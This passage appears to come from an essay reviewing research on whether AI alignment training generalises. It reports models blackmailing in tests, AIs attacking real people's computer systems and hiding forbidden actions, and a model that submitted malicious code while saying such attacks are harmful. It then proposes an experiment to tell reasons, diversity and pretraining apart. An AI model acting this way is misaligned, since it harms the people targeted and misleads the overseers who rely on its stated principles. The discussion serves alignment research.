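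Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which suggests that the models had learned more than how to recite rules. Anthropic's work on "model spec midtraining" likewise reports that teaching a model the content of its behavioural guidelines improves how later alignment training generalises.

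### Success on tests and failure in use

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AIs attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

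One of these cases shows that a model can state a principle without acting on it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

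Lindsey's statement is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on similar dilemmas transferred poorly. The successes they report are average rates on a limited set of tests, which can miss failures in rare situations. They say they cannot rule out harmful actions in situations their tests do not cover. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models.

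Other recent results are also mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness in some domains improved behaviour in others. They succeeded with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their artificial training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

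### Diversity, reasons and pretraining

Diverse training data can improve transfer by ruling out dispositions that fit a narrower sample, as placing the coins randomly did. Kutasov and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they added tool descriptions to chat-based safety training. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. Diversity does not easily explain why training on the same kinds of dilemma worked much better when the answers included ethical reasoning.

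Reasons may help because they express a rule more compactly than a list of forbidden actions. "Do not use private information to coerce people" covers blackmail by email, in a chat or through a software tool, while a list needs an entry for each. A model may still learn a narrower rule that is also short, such as "decline the opportunity in scenarios like these". But a model trained on explanations has to predict the explanation as well as the action, and the narrower rule does not help with the explanation. Even so, the model could learn to write good explanations that have little influence on what it does.

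Dispositions from pretraining could explain why both good and bad behaviour spread. On this view, a few examples make one of the model's existing characters more prominent, and the rest of that character's behaviour comes with it. The persona experiments and the effects of changing the AI's name and of training on stories support this. It could also explain poor transfer, because training may attach the good character only to familiar settings such as chats. However, stories and constitutional documents also contain reasons and varied situations, so their success fits all three explanations.

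An experiment could separate the effect of trained reasons from the effect of trained actions by giving two models different reasons for the same actions. Suppose both models learn to leave employees' private messages unread in the same office situations. One model is trained on answers that give the employees' lack of consent as the reason, and the other on answers that give the manager's lack of authorisation. Both consent and authorisation are missing in every training situation. The test then uses situations where only one is missing, such as when an employee has consented but the manager has not authorised access.

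If the stated reasons determine what carries over, the first model should read the messages and the second should not. If the models behave alike, the reasons had little effect. To test the influence of pretraining, researchers could first train copies of each model on stories about AIs that care mainly about consent or mainly about authorisation, without explaining why. They could then see whether the models' behaviour follows the stories or the reasons given later. They could also vary the number of different situations while keeping the total amount of text constant. If diversity matters most, transfer to new offices and tools should improve as that number rises, even when the training answers give no reasons.
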